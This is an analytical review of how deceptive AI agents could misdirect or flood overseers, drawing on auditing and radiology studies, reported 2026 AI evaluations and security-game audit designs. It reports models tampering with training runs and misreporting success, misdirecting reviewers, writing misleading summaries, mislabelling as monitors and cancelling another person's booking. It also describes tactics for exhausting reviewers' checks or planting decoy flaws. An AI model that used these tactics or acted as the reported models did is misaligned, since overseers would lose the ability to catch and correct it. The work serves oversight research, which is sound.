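The low score came largely from long lists. The five auditors who found the hidden error after a warning about a clean area listed about seven suspect areas each, twice as many as those who found it with no warning and no easy errors. Long lists also explain the 6.7% figure, which excludes the auditors who made them. This exclusion removed six people from the group warned about a clean area, four of whom had found the hidden error. It removed five people from the other three groups combined, three of whom had found it.

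Long lists deserve a penalty because an audit team has limited hours for following up, and a colleague who receives seven suspects may never reach the right one. But nobody followed up these lists, so we can't tell from the experiment how many hidden errors a team would have corrected. If following up takes little time, the 24% detection rate is the better guide, and the warning did little damage.

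The auditors also worked unsupervised on their own computers, in late 2008 and early 2009. Luippold acknowledges that the bank failures of those months may have made them unusually wary.

*Managing audits to manage earnings* (Luippold, Kida and colleagues, 2015), an accounting journal article, reports the same pattern. Detection was worst when managers diverted auditors to clean accounts and best when they diverted them to accounts with other errors. The study design matches the dissertation's, so the article is probably a later account of the same experiment, not independent confirmation.

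No other team seems to have repeated the experiment. *Auditor Management by the Client using the Omissions* (Zholanezhad, Kamali and Aghaei Chadegani, 2022) discusses the tactic at length, but its study of 106 auditors instead tested whether auditors think a missing transaction is less likely to be deliberate than one recorded wrongly. It found that they do.

### Reassurance and alertness

Luippold attributes his results to how risky the auditors thought the accounts were. Auditors who expected errors in the long-term assets and found none became less worried about everything else, while those who found the errors they expected became more worried and searched harder. He inferred this from the scores, since he did not ask the auditors how risky the accounts seemed while they worked.

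Some of his other measurements do not fit the idea that the auditors were reassured. Reassured auditors should have finished early, but the group warned about a clean area spent 62 minutes on the task, compared with 35 minutes for the group with no warning and no easy errors. The warned group also listed at least as many suspect areas. The times varied enormously, and some people may have left the program open while doing something else, but there is no sign that the group as a whole relaxed.

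Perhaps these auditors took the warning seriously, failed to find the error it led them to expect, and began to suspect sound accounts. Luippold suggests that they may have searched aimlessly. If so, the warning confused them instead of making them falsely confident, as military misdirection often does when it only partly works.

The evidence for alertness is also incomplete. Of Luippold's 76 auditors, 67 agreed that auditors in general dig deeper once they start finding easy errors. Five out of six auditors whose accounts contained easy errors found at least one. But among auditors who received no warning, those with easy errors in their accounts were no more likely to find the hidden error than those without. Auditors may expect a few mistakes in any set of accounts and become concerned only when the mistakes confirm a particular worry. Luippold adds that the warning and the errors might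 have had the same effect in different parts of the accounts, but he did not test this.

If finding the errors had made the auditors suspicious of management, they should also have given more sceptical answers in the questionnaire that followed. The four groups did not differ in scepticism. However, the questions were about managers in general, and an auditor can distrust one company without changing her view of the rest. Sceptical auditors did score higher than trusting ones (0.26 compared with 0.07), but they answered the questionnaire after the search, so finding a false figure that helped the company meet its target may have made some of them sceptical.

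Three quarters of the auditors said they would find managers more credible if the managers pointed out risky areas, which is particularly relevant to AI agents that recommend files for review. Three quarters also disagreed that managers use easy errors as a distraction. A decoy should in principle count as evidence against its source, but these auditors would apparently have counted it in the source's favour.

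Alertness may also be limited to the source that caused it. *Real earnings management* means changing business decisions, such as by postponing spending, to reach a profit target without breaking accounting rules. *How and why does real earnings management affect auditors' evaluations* describes an experiment in which seeing a company do this affected auditors' decisions about unrelated parts of its accounts. But *Client Ethical Behavior Contrast Effects on Auditors’ Evaluations of Real Earnings Management* reports that auditors who had just dealt with a badly behaved client thought the next client's accounts were less likely to be misstated, presumably because that client looked better by comparison. If code reviewers react the same way, a reviewer who catches one careless agent may read the rest of its work more closely and then be too lenient with the next agent.

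### How the two strategies overlap

The warning about a clean area was misdirection because it gave the auditors a believable reason to look away from staff pay, and a false alarm because it led them to check a place where nothing was wrong. Searchers who find nothing therefore cannot tell from that result which strategy was used. Misdirection can also point to a place with real errors. The other warned group found some in the long-term assets, while the error that mattered was elsewhere.

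A deceptive AI can vary how many false leads it produces and how believable each one is. Suppose an overseer can make 20 checks a week. Ten false leads that she is 90% likely to follow would each use up a check with that probability, or nine checks on average. Ninety false leads that she is 10% likely to follow would also use up nine. After following the believable leads, she may think she has covered the riskiest work, whereas the 90 weak ones give her good reason to distrust their source.

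A lead can use up a check that the overseer needed elsewhere, and it can also make her use her remaining checks less well. The false-alarm strategy works mainly by using up checks, although the cry-wolf effect adds to the damage. The view that misdirection is worse depends on it making her search less well, because otherwise one misleading note would use up only one check.

Luippold's experiment mostly concerns how a warning changes the way people search. He set the auditors no time limit, so an hour spent on equipment did not have to come out of the time for staff pay. Any harm from the warning had to come from what it made them think or from their own decision about when to stop. In a real audit the hours are limited, so the same warning could also take time away from other accounts. Luippold cites Caramanis and Lennox, who found larger upward adjustments to profits at Greek companies where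 auditors had worked fewer hours. This correlation doesn't prove that managers take advantage of less thorough audits, but it fits that idea.

The distinction between the strategies matters less when the overseer has few checks. Three false leads would barely slow a large security team, but they would use up all the checks available to the reviewer in the online shop, whether or not the results reassured her.

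### Missing a second problem after finding the first

A deceiver could also leave an easy problem for the overseer to find, hoping that she will then stop searching. Radiologists have studied a similar error, called satisfaction of search, since the 1960s. Someone who finds one abnormality in a scan becomes more likely to miss another. The review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) attributes up to a third of certain kinds of reading errors to this effect.

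*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman who had a lump in her right breast, where a mammogram showed a tumour. A later scan showed a mass in her left breast, which proved to be a second cancer. When doctors went back to the mammogram, they found a sign of it that they had overlooked. Nobody was trying to mislead them, and the lump was a good reason to look at the right breast, but it may still have drawn their attention away from the left.

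In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. They hid faint faces, some easy to see and some hard, in photographs of forests and asked 60 people with no medical training to find them. The volunteers found 58% of the hard faces when the picture contained no other face, but 48% when the same picture also contained an easy one. Eighteen radiologists did the same task at a congress in Vienna, and their success rate fell from 69% to 50%. Medical training evidently did not prevent the effect, although the group was too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and looking for faces in forests differs from looking for tumours.

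Volunteers were worse at finding hard faces after finding an easy one partly because they stopped searching sooner. When they missed a hard face, they had searched for 12.8 seconds on average if they had found an easy face, compared with 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Those who tended to keep searching after a first find also showed a smaller drop in their ability to find hard faces.

Researchers had largely given up on this explanation. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* calls the idea of an early exit incorrect, because radiologists in an older study spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. But total time includes time spent examining what has already been found. Hollingworth and colleagues point to a later study of chest scans in which researchers added an obvious nodule, a small growth, to some scans. Radiologists spent 9 seconds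 longer on the part of the scan with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, so the total barely changed.

The same thing could have happened to the auditors who spent 62 minutes on their task. They may have given the long-term assets so much attention that they looked at staff pay less carefully, even though they worked longer overall. Luippold's program recorded the time spent on each page, but he compared only the total times.

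Stopping early is only one reason people miss a second item after finding a first. Adamo and colleagues describe evidence that the first find also takes up attention and memory needed for the next one, and prepares people to see more of the same. In simulated baggage screening, people missed the second item more often when it differed from the first. An AI that planted a harmless flaw might therefore choose one unlike the flaw it wanted to hide. Adamo and colleagues also warn that a common way of calculating the effect exaggerates it by leaving out cases in which the harder target happened to be easy enough to find first. The effect is smaller with a better method but does not disappear.

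Tools that highlight suspicious areas have not been a reliable remedy. In one study, radiologists missed more of the other abnormalities when an injected dye made some stand out. The researchers suspected that the bright areas had drawn attention from the rest of the image. In another study, software that marked suspicious areas made no difference. Even honest highlighting can therefore make a searcher miss things.

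The radiology results suggest that planting an easy problem would help a deceiver, but in Luippold's experiment easy errors had no effect alone and seemed to backfire when combined with a warning. This may be because a tumour gives a radiologist no reason to think that someone is hiding another, while an error in the accounts is evidence about whoever prepared them. A single find can also answer the main question behind many scans, such as whether the patient has cancer, but an auditor who finds one error still has to decide whether the rest of the accounts are right.

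Code review has something in common with both. A reviewer who finds an ordinary bug may feel that she has done her job, especially if she is short of time. If the bug looks deliberate or confirms an earlier warning, she has more reason to keep looking. A deceptive agent that planted a flaw would have to guess which way she would react. If it sent her to sound code instead, she would find no flaw there to make her suspicious.

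### Looking at the right place for the wrong thing

Overseers can also miss something directly in front of them. Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five sets of scans. As *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts, the last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

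Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on another task. Luippold describes an earlier experiment by Neisser, in which people watched a video of a ball being passed around while a woman with an umbrella walked into the scene. Everyone who just watched the video noticed her, but only 21% of those told to count the passes did. The radiologists had a similarly narrow task, and they were looking for bright spots, while the gorilla was dark.

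The gorilla study is weaker evidence about real mistakes than its fame suggests. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists have no professional reason to look for gorillas, but they train to notice medical problems other than the one they are looking for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five papers on the effect in radiology, though some used more realistic surprises, such as a large breast mass. Nobody misdirected the radiologists in the gorilla study either, since the nodules they were looking for were really there.

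The study does show that a reviewer can open the right file without checking it. Suppose the agent in the online shop asks the reviewer to make sure that the new payment code runs fast enough. She reads every line of the flawed file with speed in mind and may still overlook the flaw that exposes customers' records. The agent would have influenced what she looked for without sending her to a different file. Spreading checks evenly across the files would not fully solve this, because she could still look for the wrong problem in the flawed file.

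An automated monitor might avoid some of these mistakes. If its developers make it read all 60 files and record every problem, it cannot stop after finding the first problem. But if they tell it to concentrate on one kind of problem, or give it the agent's summary before the code, it may also overlook problems that the instruction or summary doesn't mention. The experiments on auditors and radiologists cannot show how often that would happen.

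## What AI systems have been seen to do

Most of the direct evidence on AI systems dates from 2026. Many apparent attempts to mislead overseers turn out to be false alarms or careless work, and the clearest cases of deception come from simulations that researchers built to provoke it. In nearly all of those cases, the AI hid what it had done rather than directing attention elsewhere.

### False alarms in tests for sabotage

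The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether AI research assistants would undermine safety research of their own accord. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) describes the test, which put four Claude models in 297 simulated scenarios set inside AI companies. Each model carried out whole research tasks alone, some of which threatened its own continued operation. An AI judge searched the records for sabotage, and people reviewed its findings.

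The judge flagged some runs, but the human reviewers attributed every flag to the judge's own errors and found no unprompted sabotage, so the judge's precision was zero. This is weak evidence of the judge's quality, because if no model sabotaged anything, even an excellent judge's flags would all be false. UK AISI's summary doesn't give the number of runs or flags, so it is unclear how much of the reviewers' time the false alarms took.

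The result also doesn't show how often the judge would miss real sabotage. An earlier round of tests, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), had the same problem. The researchers had no confirmed sabotage to tune their automated grader on, so they relied on people reading the transcripts.

Other AI auditors flag problems more readily. A researcher's comment in *research sabotage in ml codebases* describes Gemini 3.1 marking nearly everything it reviewed as suspicious. It often put the chance of sabotage above 90% or below 20%, despite instructions to give more moderate estimates. Finding suspicious choices was often easier than working out whether they were deliberate. The same difficulty arose when Google DeepMind tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. According to *Gram* (2026), the models misbehaved in about 2–3%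 of runs, but many of these cases were due to overeagerness.

The false alarms in the UK AISI tests drew reviewers' attention to harmless runs, but there is no sign that a model caused them on purpose or that they hid anything.

### AI-written bug reports at curl

Only a small team maintains curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations. Outsiders send the team reports of possible security flaws. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer says that assessing a report takes hours to days (Stenberg, 2026).

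Until early 2026, curl paid rewards for reports of security flaws. LINUX.ORG.RU's *curl resumes accepting vulnerability reports after a month-long break* (2026, in Russian) describes how polished but empty AI-written reports began to arrive in large numbers in 2025. The share of reports that the team confirmed fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. One report, which curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg analysed in a talk, described a function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. In January 2026 the team received seven reports in 16 hours, and had by then received 20 that year, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026). Some of the seven described ordinary bugs, but none identified a security flaw.

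The team then stopped paying rewards. According to the Linux news site LWN, it had already tried several other remedies. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People the team banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the made-up reports had almost stopped by October. The team was still overloaded, because accurate reports kept arriving and take longer to assess than bad ones. It accepted no security reports in July. In October it received about ten a day for several days, and Stenberg wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026) that he spent most of a week sorting them. From October 26, the team asked people to submit all but the most serious reports in public, so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities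 in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes the key maintainers as overloaded and expects no relief for months.

On 5 November a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had chosen to join, sent the team 45 claimed security flaws in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
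| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% of these reports were correct as security warnings, but 91% identified something that needed fixing, so few were false alarms in the strict sense. The one report that was completely wrong suggested a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

By the autumn, filtering out invented reports would have done little to help curl. A deceptive agent could likewise keep its reviewers busy with real but trivial problems, and they would have little reason to fault it for any one of them. The curl reports took up a great deal of attention but did not hide any wrongdoing. People chose to send or invite them, and Stenberg describes no attempt to draw the team away from a particular flaw.

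### Write-ups that persuade reviewers

An AI can also influence its reviewers by how it describes its own work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, collects examples from one AI safety researcher's use of AI models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The examples don't come from a controlled experiment. The researcher also gave the models unusually long and difficult tasks with results that were hard to check, which probably made the problems more common.

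A second AI often reviewed the first one's work. Sometimes the write-up convinced the reviewer that the first AI had accomplished something it had not. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to much less critical reviews.

In one case, a user asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran the unchanged code. In its summary, the model described the old versions as kept for compatibility. When the user asked directly whether it had made the change, it said no.

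In another case, several agents had worked separately on improving a score, and the author asked a model to combine their approaches. One was blatant cheating, which made its results look much better. The model did not point this out until the author asked, and by then the author had wasted time on the combined version.

These write-ups mostly hid shortcomings. A long list of completed items may draw a reviewer's eye to the finished parts, but gives her no reason to look in the wrong place. The softer instructions affected how critically the reviewing agents looked, which is more like asking a code reviewer to check only for speed.

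The author doubts that the models intended any of this, and had not seen Anthropic's models tell a clear, obviously deliberate lie. The author suggests instead that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to grade. The models readily admitted the problem when asked, which fits that explanation, but a reviewer who did not know what to ask would still have been misled. The author thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would become much rarer within a year, so newer models may do it less.

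AI agents have also misled each other about their reasons. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which personal agents divided up work for four employees. Private messages revealed that two of the employees refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, but the work required one of the two to do so. The agents had instructions to keep such information private, while another agent repeatedly asked them to explain their choices.

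Of 140 agents running on models that anyone can download, 135 tried to avoid the pairing. Although nobody had told them to deceive, 107 of those 135 gave a false reason or presented a true but secondary reason as the real one. Some insisted that their employee was well suited to the other task, although her messages showed that she was unprepared for it.

A true but secondary reason works much like misdirection, because it gives the person asking something plausible to examine instead of the real reason. But these agents were misleading their colleagues' agents, not an overseer, while protecting an employee's secret. The researchers had also given each honest option a drawback, since an agent that refused to explain itself would hold up the work and one that revealed the secret would fail its employee. Taraz and colleagues compared what the agents said with what the agents knew, and did not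 try to establish intent.

### Sabotage made to look like success

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of deliberate deception. In one of its simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project. The team planned to train a model in a way that would reduce its capacity for introspection. Gemini had objected, but the project lead had overruled it and restricted what it could post.

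Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the training run, the team would notice and restart it. It instead tampered with the run so that the training would finish normally without removing anything. It then reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted the tampering only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved inputs and whether the summary had left out any changes.

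This was concealment, because the normal-looking records and bland summary gave the team no reason to look anywhere in particular. If the project lead had not asked, the team would have released a model that it wrongly believed had received the planned training.

Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario, covertly in 11 and openly in eight. Of the 11 other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, in one of its 20 runs. Most of the others sometimes interfered without permission but told the team. These figures are a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and refined this one partly against Gemini. In 12 of its runs, Gemini remarked that it might be in a test. It interfered covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, but that difference is too small to show whether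 the suspicion affected its behaviour.

In one variant, Gemini invented the results that the team expected, misdirected a reviewer by sending them to a different saved copy of the model, and altered records to cover the mismatch. The project lead caught the tampering by comparing the files byte by byte.

Gemini then confessed, reasoning that "a massive investigation" would halt the project. The confession was true, but like a false alarm, it was meant to give overseers a great deal to investigate.

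UK AISI also tested what models do when sabotage is already under way. It gave each model the record of a task in which another model had begun to sabotage the research, presented that record as the model's own work, and let it continue. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as benign 65% of the time while its private reasoning showed otherwise, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. All four models could also tell these tests from real use when asked.

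An AI overseer can also hide things. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told in the prompt that developers would use such labels to train refusals out of future models, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When told instead that the wrong label would discourage refusals, it gave the wrong label 17% of the time.

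The judge models suppressed true alarms to avoid what would follow. Giving them the option to decline reduced the problem, but Sonnet 4.6 still chose the wrong label 27% of the time. The researchers had picked refusals over issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary work. Even so, a company that uses one model to check another cannot assume that the monitor detected no problem just because it raised no alarm.

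Red-team studies, in which researchers have a person or an AI try to get past an overseer, show that sabotage can be hard to catch. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) adds that current models do not appear to attempt sabotage on their own.

### A blind audit of five models

Anthropic tested whether its usual pre-release checks would expose a saboteur model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, such as by deleting data or breaking code. They added two benign models and asked Bowman to work out which were which. An automated auditing agent first ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Bowman, who does similar work in the company's real audits, then had two hours to study the results.

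He classified all five models correctly, which someone guessing by coin toss would do about 3% of the time. He put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company at more than 97%. He also suspected the benign models, but put the chance below 50% for each. One of them had written a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, but he could not find a second clear example. In a real audit, the company would have followed up such warning signs, so it would have used up further checks even on the benign models.

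On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the other two correctly in individual conversations, but those warnings didn't show up in its overall summary or average scores. All five models behaved more erratically than the ones Anthropic had released, so the evidence of sabotage was mixed with many other signs of trouble. For anyone who looked only at the summary and averages, these accidental oddities hid the sabotage much as a flood of false alarms would. Bowman found the evidence of sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

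The saboteurs did not try to hide what they were doing or draw attention away from it. The researchers had not trained them to conceal their behaviour or evade the audit, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to sabotage Anthropic. The audit therefore shows that a person with an automated assistant can catch a saboteur that makes no effort to avoid detection. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch models that only underperform in subtle ways or that behave well whenever they suspect a test.

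### Whether any AI has chosen these strategies unprompted

None of these studies recorded an AI deliberately raising false alarms to use up its overseers' checks. The closest case to unprompted misdirection of an overseer is the run in which Gemini sent a reviewer to a different copy of the model. The researchers describe only one such run, and it happened in a simulation they had designed to find misbehaviour.

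There is no comparable case from real use. Taraz and colleagues observe that the largest real-world incidents of 2026 all involved agents that already had an adversarial task, such as a hacking test. They mention one exception. A man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent cancelled another member's booking. That agent exceeded its instructions, but the account does not describe it misleading anyone who was checking its work.

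This absence is only weak evidence that AI systems don't use these strategies. Successful misdirection leaves the overseer satisfied, so nobody would report it. A deliberate false alarm could also be mistaken for an accidental one. If a model in the UK AISI tests had triggered a flag from the judge on purpose, the reviewers would have opened the run, found no sabotage and probably concluded that the judge had made a mistake. To tell the difference, they would have had to check what else the model was doing while they were busy with the flag.

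## Which oversight designs catch each strategy

An overseer often cannot tell whether an agent raised a false alarm or recommended the wrong file deliberately or by mistake. But she can decide in advance how to divide her checks, so that neither false alarms nor bad recommendations use up too many of them. Researchers have studied this problem for airports, hospitals and security operations centres, often as a game between a defender with few checks and an opponent who knows how the defender uses them. Almost none of this work used an AI agent as the opponent, and few of the tests included deliberate false leads.

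### Choosing checks by chance

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to how it will allocate limited resources. An attacker observes this commitment and then picks the target with the highest expected gain. The defender can commit to probabilities instead of a fixed plan, so that the attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded, but not which ones will be guarded that day.

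Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two files. A flaw in the payment code would be worth 4 to the agent, a flaw in the login code would be worth 1, and a flaw that she catches would be worth nothing. If she always checks the payment code, the agent puts its flaw in the login code and gains 1. If she tosses a coin, the agent chooses the payment code and gains 2 on average. She does best when both files are equally attractive to the agent. If she checks the payment code with probability *p*, this happens when:

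4 × (1 − *p*) = 1 × *p*, so *p* = 0.8

The agent then expects to gain 0.8 whichever file it chooses. Its recommendations make no difference either, as long as she picks the file at random and sticks to the result.

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, report that the US air marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used these games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues propose using the games to assign reviewers to different areas of AI work, such as coding and medicine. They argue for this but don't test it on AI systems, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to estimate how much harm each kind of failure could do, so the 4 and the 1 in the example would be guesses in practice.

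Harsh penalties are a poor substitute for checks in some of these games. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses the "paradox of penalties", which arises when the auditor does not commit to a policy in advance. A larger penalty makes wrongdoing less tempting, so the auditor can save effort by checking less often. In equilibrium the amount of wrongdoing stays the same, because it depends only on the auditor's costs and benefits.

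### Fixed priorities, budgets and random order

Many security teams check the most severe alarms first. This is sensible if attackers don't know the order, but an attacker who knows it can choose an attack that sets off only low-priority alarms.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of choosing which alarms to investigate when there are too many to check. The researchers ran recorded attacks through a common intrusion detector and scaled up the ordinary traffic to produce about 92,000 false alarms every half hour. The defender could investigate roughly 1,000 of them. The attacker knew the defender's policy and everything that had happened so far, but not which alarms the defender would check next. Following the detector's built-in priorities worked worst. Splitting the checks evenly between types of alarm worked much better, and a randomised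 policy that the researchers trained against the attacker did about 50% better than the even split. The trained policy lost only about 5% of its performance when the defender misjudged the attacker's resources.

A defender can also limit how many checks each type of alarm can use and randomize the order in which the types are checked. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes such a policy for Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open patients' records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday and set off more than 30,000 alarms about possible snooping. The policy was tested on alarms from 28 days of the hospital's records, with 50 employees as imaginary attackers. With 90 checks for an average of about 420 alarms, it deterred all 50. Checking alarms in order of potential harm did very poorly because the attackers could predict the order.

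This kind of deterrence depends on the attacker caring about the penalty, and the researchers chose the penalty's size. A hospital employee could lose a job, but it is less clear what an AI agent would lose. Yan and colleagues also assumed that attackers could not change the usual number of alarms. That assumption is reasonable for someone who wants to read a neighbour's medical record, but it rules out the false-alarm strategy.

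If an agent can add false alarms, giving each type of alarm its own budget of checks could help or backfire, depending on which type the agent floods. Suppose an overseer has ten checks and gives two to each of five types of alarm. Each type has one honest false alarm, and a monitor flags the agent's bad action 80% of the time. If the agent adds 45 false alarms of a different type, the overseer still checks every alarm of the bad action's type and catches the action 80% of the time. If the agent adds them to the same type, the flagged action is one of 47 alarms sharing two checks, and the overseer's chance of catching it falls to 3%, or 10% if she moves unused checks over from the other types. Without budgets, her chance would be 16% in either case.

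*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to modelling an opponent of this kind. It studies people who misreport information to obtain benefits or credit, and assumes that they settle on the pattern of reports that is worst for the auditor. Its methods efficiently calculate the best audit policy, even with a limited budget, and the policy can respond to the pattern of reports. But the auditor in this model checks people's claims, so the model would need adapting to cover an agent that plants decoys.

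### When the opponent can add alarms

In *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), Shah, Sinha and colleagues worked with the US Army Research Lab to test a system that decides when a security operations centre should bring in extra analysts, including against deliberate floods of alarms. The simulated centre received about 1,919 ordinary alarms an hour and could process 1,920, so it had almost no spare regular capacity. It also had a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections to use over two weeks. The attacker could see the backlog and the remaining reserve, and chose when to send additional alarms. Delays of more than four hours counted as unacceptable.

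| Alarms the attacker could add | Daily limit on added alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28,800 | Yes | Delays never exceeded two hours |
| 28,800 | No | Delays stayed under two hours 97% of the time and never exceeded three |
| 31,680 | Yes | Delays exceeded four hours 22% of the time |

The attacker's success depended on whether it could add more alarms than the defender had spare capacity to inspect. A 10% advantage was enough to cause serious delays, even though the 31,680 added alarms were only about 5% of the centre's normal volume.

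Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a centre that works at a constant speed. If the attacker's alarms do not outnumber the reserve, the defender can very probably keep the backlog under control by bringing in just enough extra inspections to remove the excess whenever the backlog passes a set level. If the attacker has an advantage of more than 4,800 alarms, it can almost always cause a backlog of about four hours, whatever the defender does.

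An attacker could cause long delays even when the defender had enough capacity. The defender had to assign extra analysts in blocks of 60 inspections, so an attacker could send alarms 30 at a time and make it use up its reserve on fairly few alarms. Delays then exceeded four hours 12% of the time. After the researchers retrained the defender against this trick, delays stayed under two hours 95% of the time.

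The simulation measured delays, not missed attacks, and covered only a quick first look at each alarm. A full investigation takes longer. In a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026), analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for one serious alarm. At that rate, 45 false alarms would take 7.5 to 15 hours to investigate, while an AI agent might cause them in minutes. An overseer who relied only on extra staff would probably fall behind. To keep up, she would have to make checks much faster or limit how many alarms the agent can raise.

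### What random checks can and cannot do

Suppose an agent submits 100 pieces of work, one of them bad, and the overseer can make ten checks. A monitor flags the bad item 80% of the time and also raises five accidental false alarms. Checking a bad item always reveals that it is bad. There are at most six alarms, so the overseer can check them all and has an 80% chance of catching the bad item.

The agent now causes 45 more false alarms. If the monitor flags the bad item, it is one of 51 alarms, and she checks ten of them at random:

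0.8 × 10/51 ≈ 16%

If the agent instead persuades her to spend all ten checks in the wrong area, her chance is zero.

To guard against this, she could assign five of her checks by chance among all 100 items and ignore both the monitor and the agent when she does so. These random checks find the bad item 5% of the time. Her other five checks go to alarms, or to wherever the agent sends her. She misses the bad item only if both sets of checks miss it, so her chance of catching it is:

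- with no deception, 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × 5/6) ≈ 68%
- with 45 added false alarms, 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × 5/51) ≈ 12%
- with complete misdirection, 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0) = 5%

Random checks therefore help against misdirection but are slightly harmful against a flood. A check on an alarm is more likely to find the bad item than a random check as long as the monitor has flagged fewer than 80 of the 100 items. Random checks lower the overseer's chance of finding the bad item by about 12 percentage points on an ordinary day and raise it by five on a day when the agent misdirects her. For a single decision, they are worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of complete misdirection is above 70%.

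She can get most of the benefit more cheaply. With no flood, she never needs more than six checks for the alarms, so she can assign the other four at random without giving anything up. Almost the whole cost comes from the fifth random check, which leaves one alarm unexamined. The table adds a case in which the agent conceals the bad item well enough that the monitor flags it only 20% of the time:

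| | No random checks | Four random checks | Five random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 80% | 81% | 68% |
| 45 added false alarms | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| Complete misdirection | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| Better concealment | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Complete misdirection, 30 times | 0% | 71% | 79% |

The last row shows how much repetition matters. If the agent misbehaves in 30 separate batches and misdirects her every time, five fresh random checks per batch will catch it at least once with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for repeated audits:

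chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)<sup>*c*</sup>

Here *n* is the number of items, *m* is the number of checks, *d* is the chance that a check recognises a problem, and *c* is the number of rounds. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and recognises 80% of the faults in them. One audit finds a given fault 32% of the time, and three audits find it 69% of the time. Careful checks also matter. If the overseer recognised a bad item only half the time, her 79% would fall to 53%.

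Repeated random checks don't help against a single irreversible act. An agent that steals customer records once faces a 5% chance of detection, and the overseer may not get another chance to catch it. Even an agent that keeps misbehaving would get an average of about 19 bad items past the overseer before being caught. Random checks suit small, repeated wrongdoing, or work that the overseer can still reverse after a late discovery.

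Random reviews of unflagged work also help the overseer find what her monitor misses. If she only checks alarms, she never learns about bad items that raised none. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* includes a hidden random review for this reason. Such a review would also cover anything someone has exempted from monitoring, such as a test folder.

### Combining alarms into risk scores

Risk-based alerting ranks each alarm partly by the other alarms around it. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data might each be harmless. If all three happen on one computer in one day, an intruder may have installed malicious software and begun to steal files.

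Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic test of the idea. Their program gives an alarm a higher score if:

- the rule behind it has a high severity level
- many other alarms occur close to it
- those alarms are of many different types
- its own type is rare
- it does not recur at regular intervals

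On average across eight datasets, a real alarm had a 92% chance of ranking above a false one. Ranking alarms by severity alone gave 72%, and random ranking would give 50%. The variety of nearby alarms was the most useful signal, while rarity and irregular timing added little.

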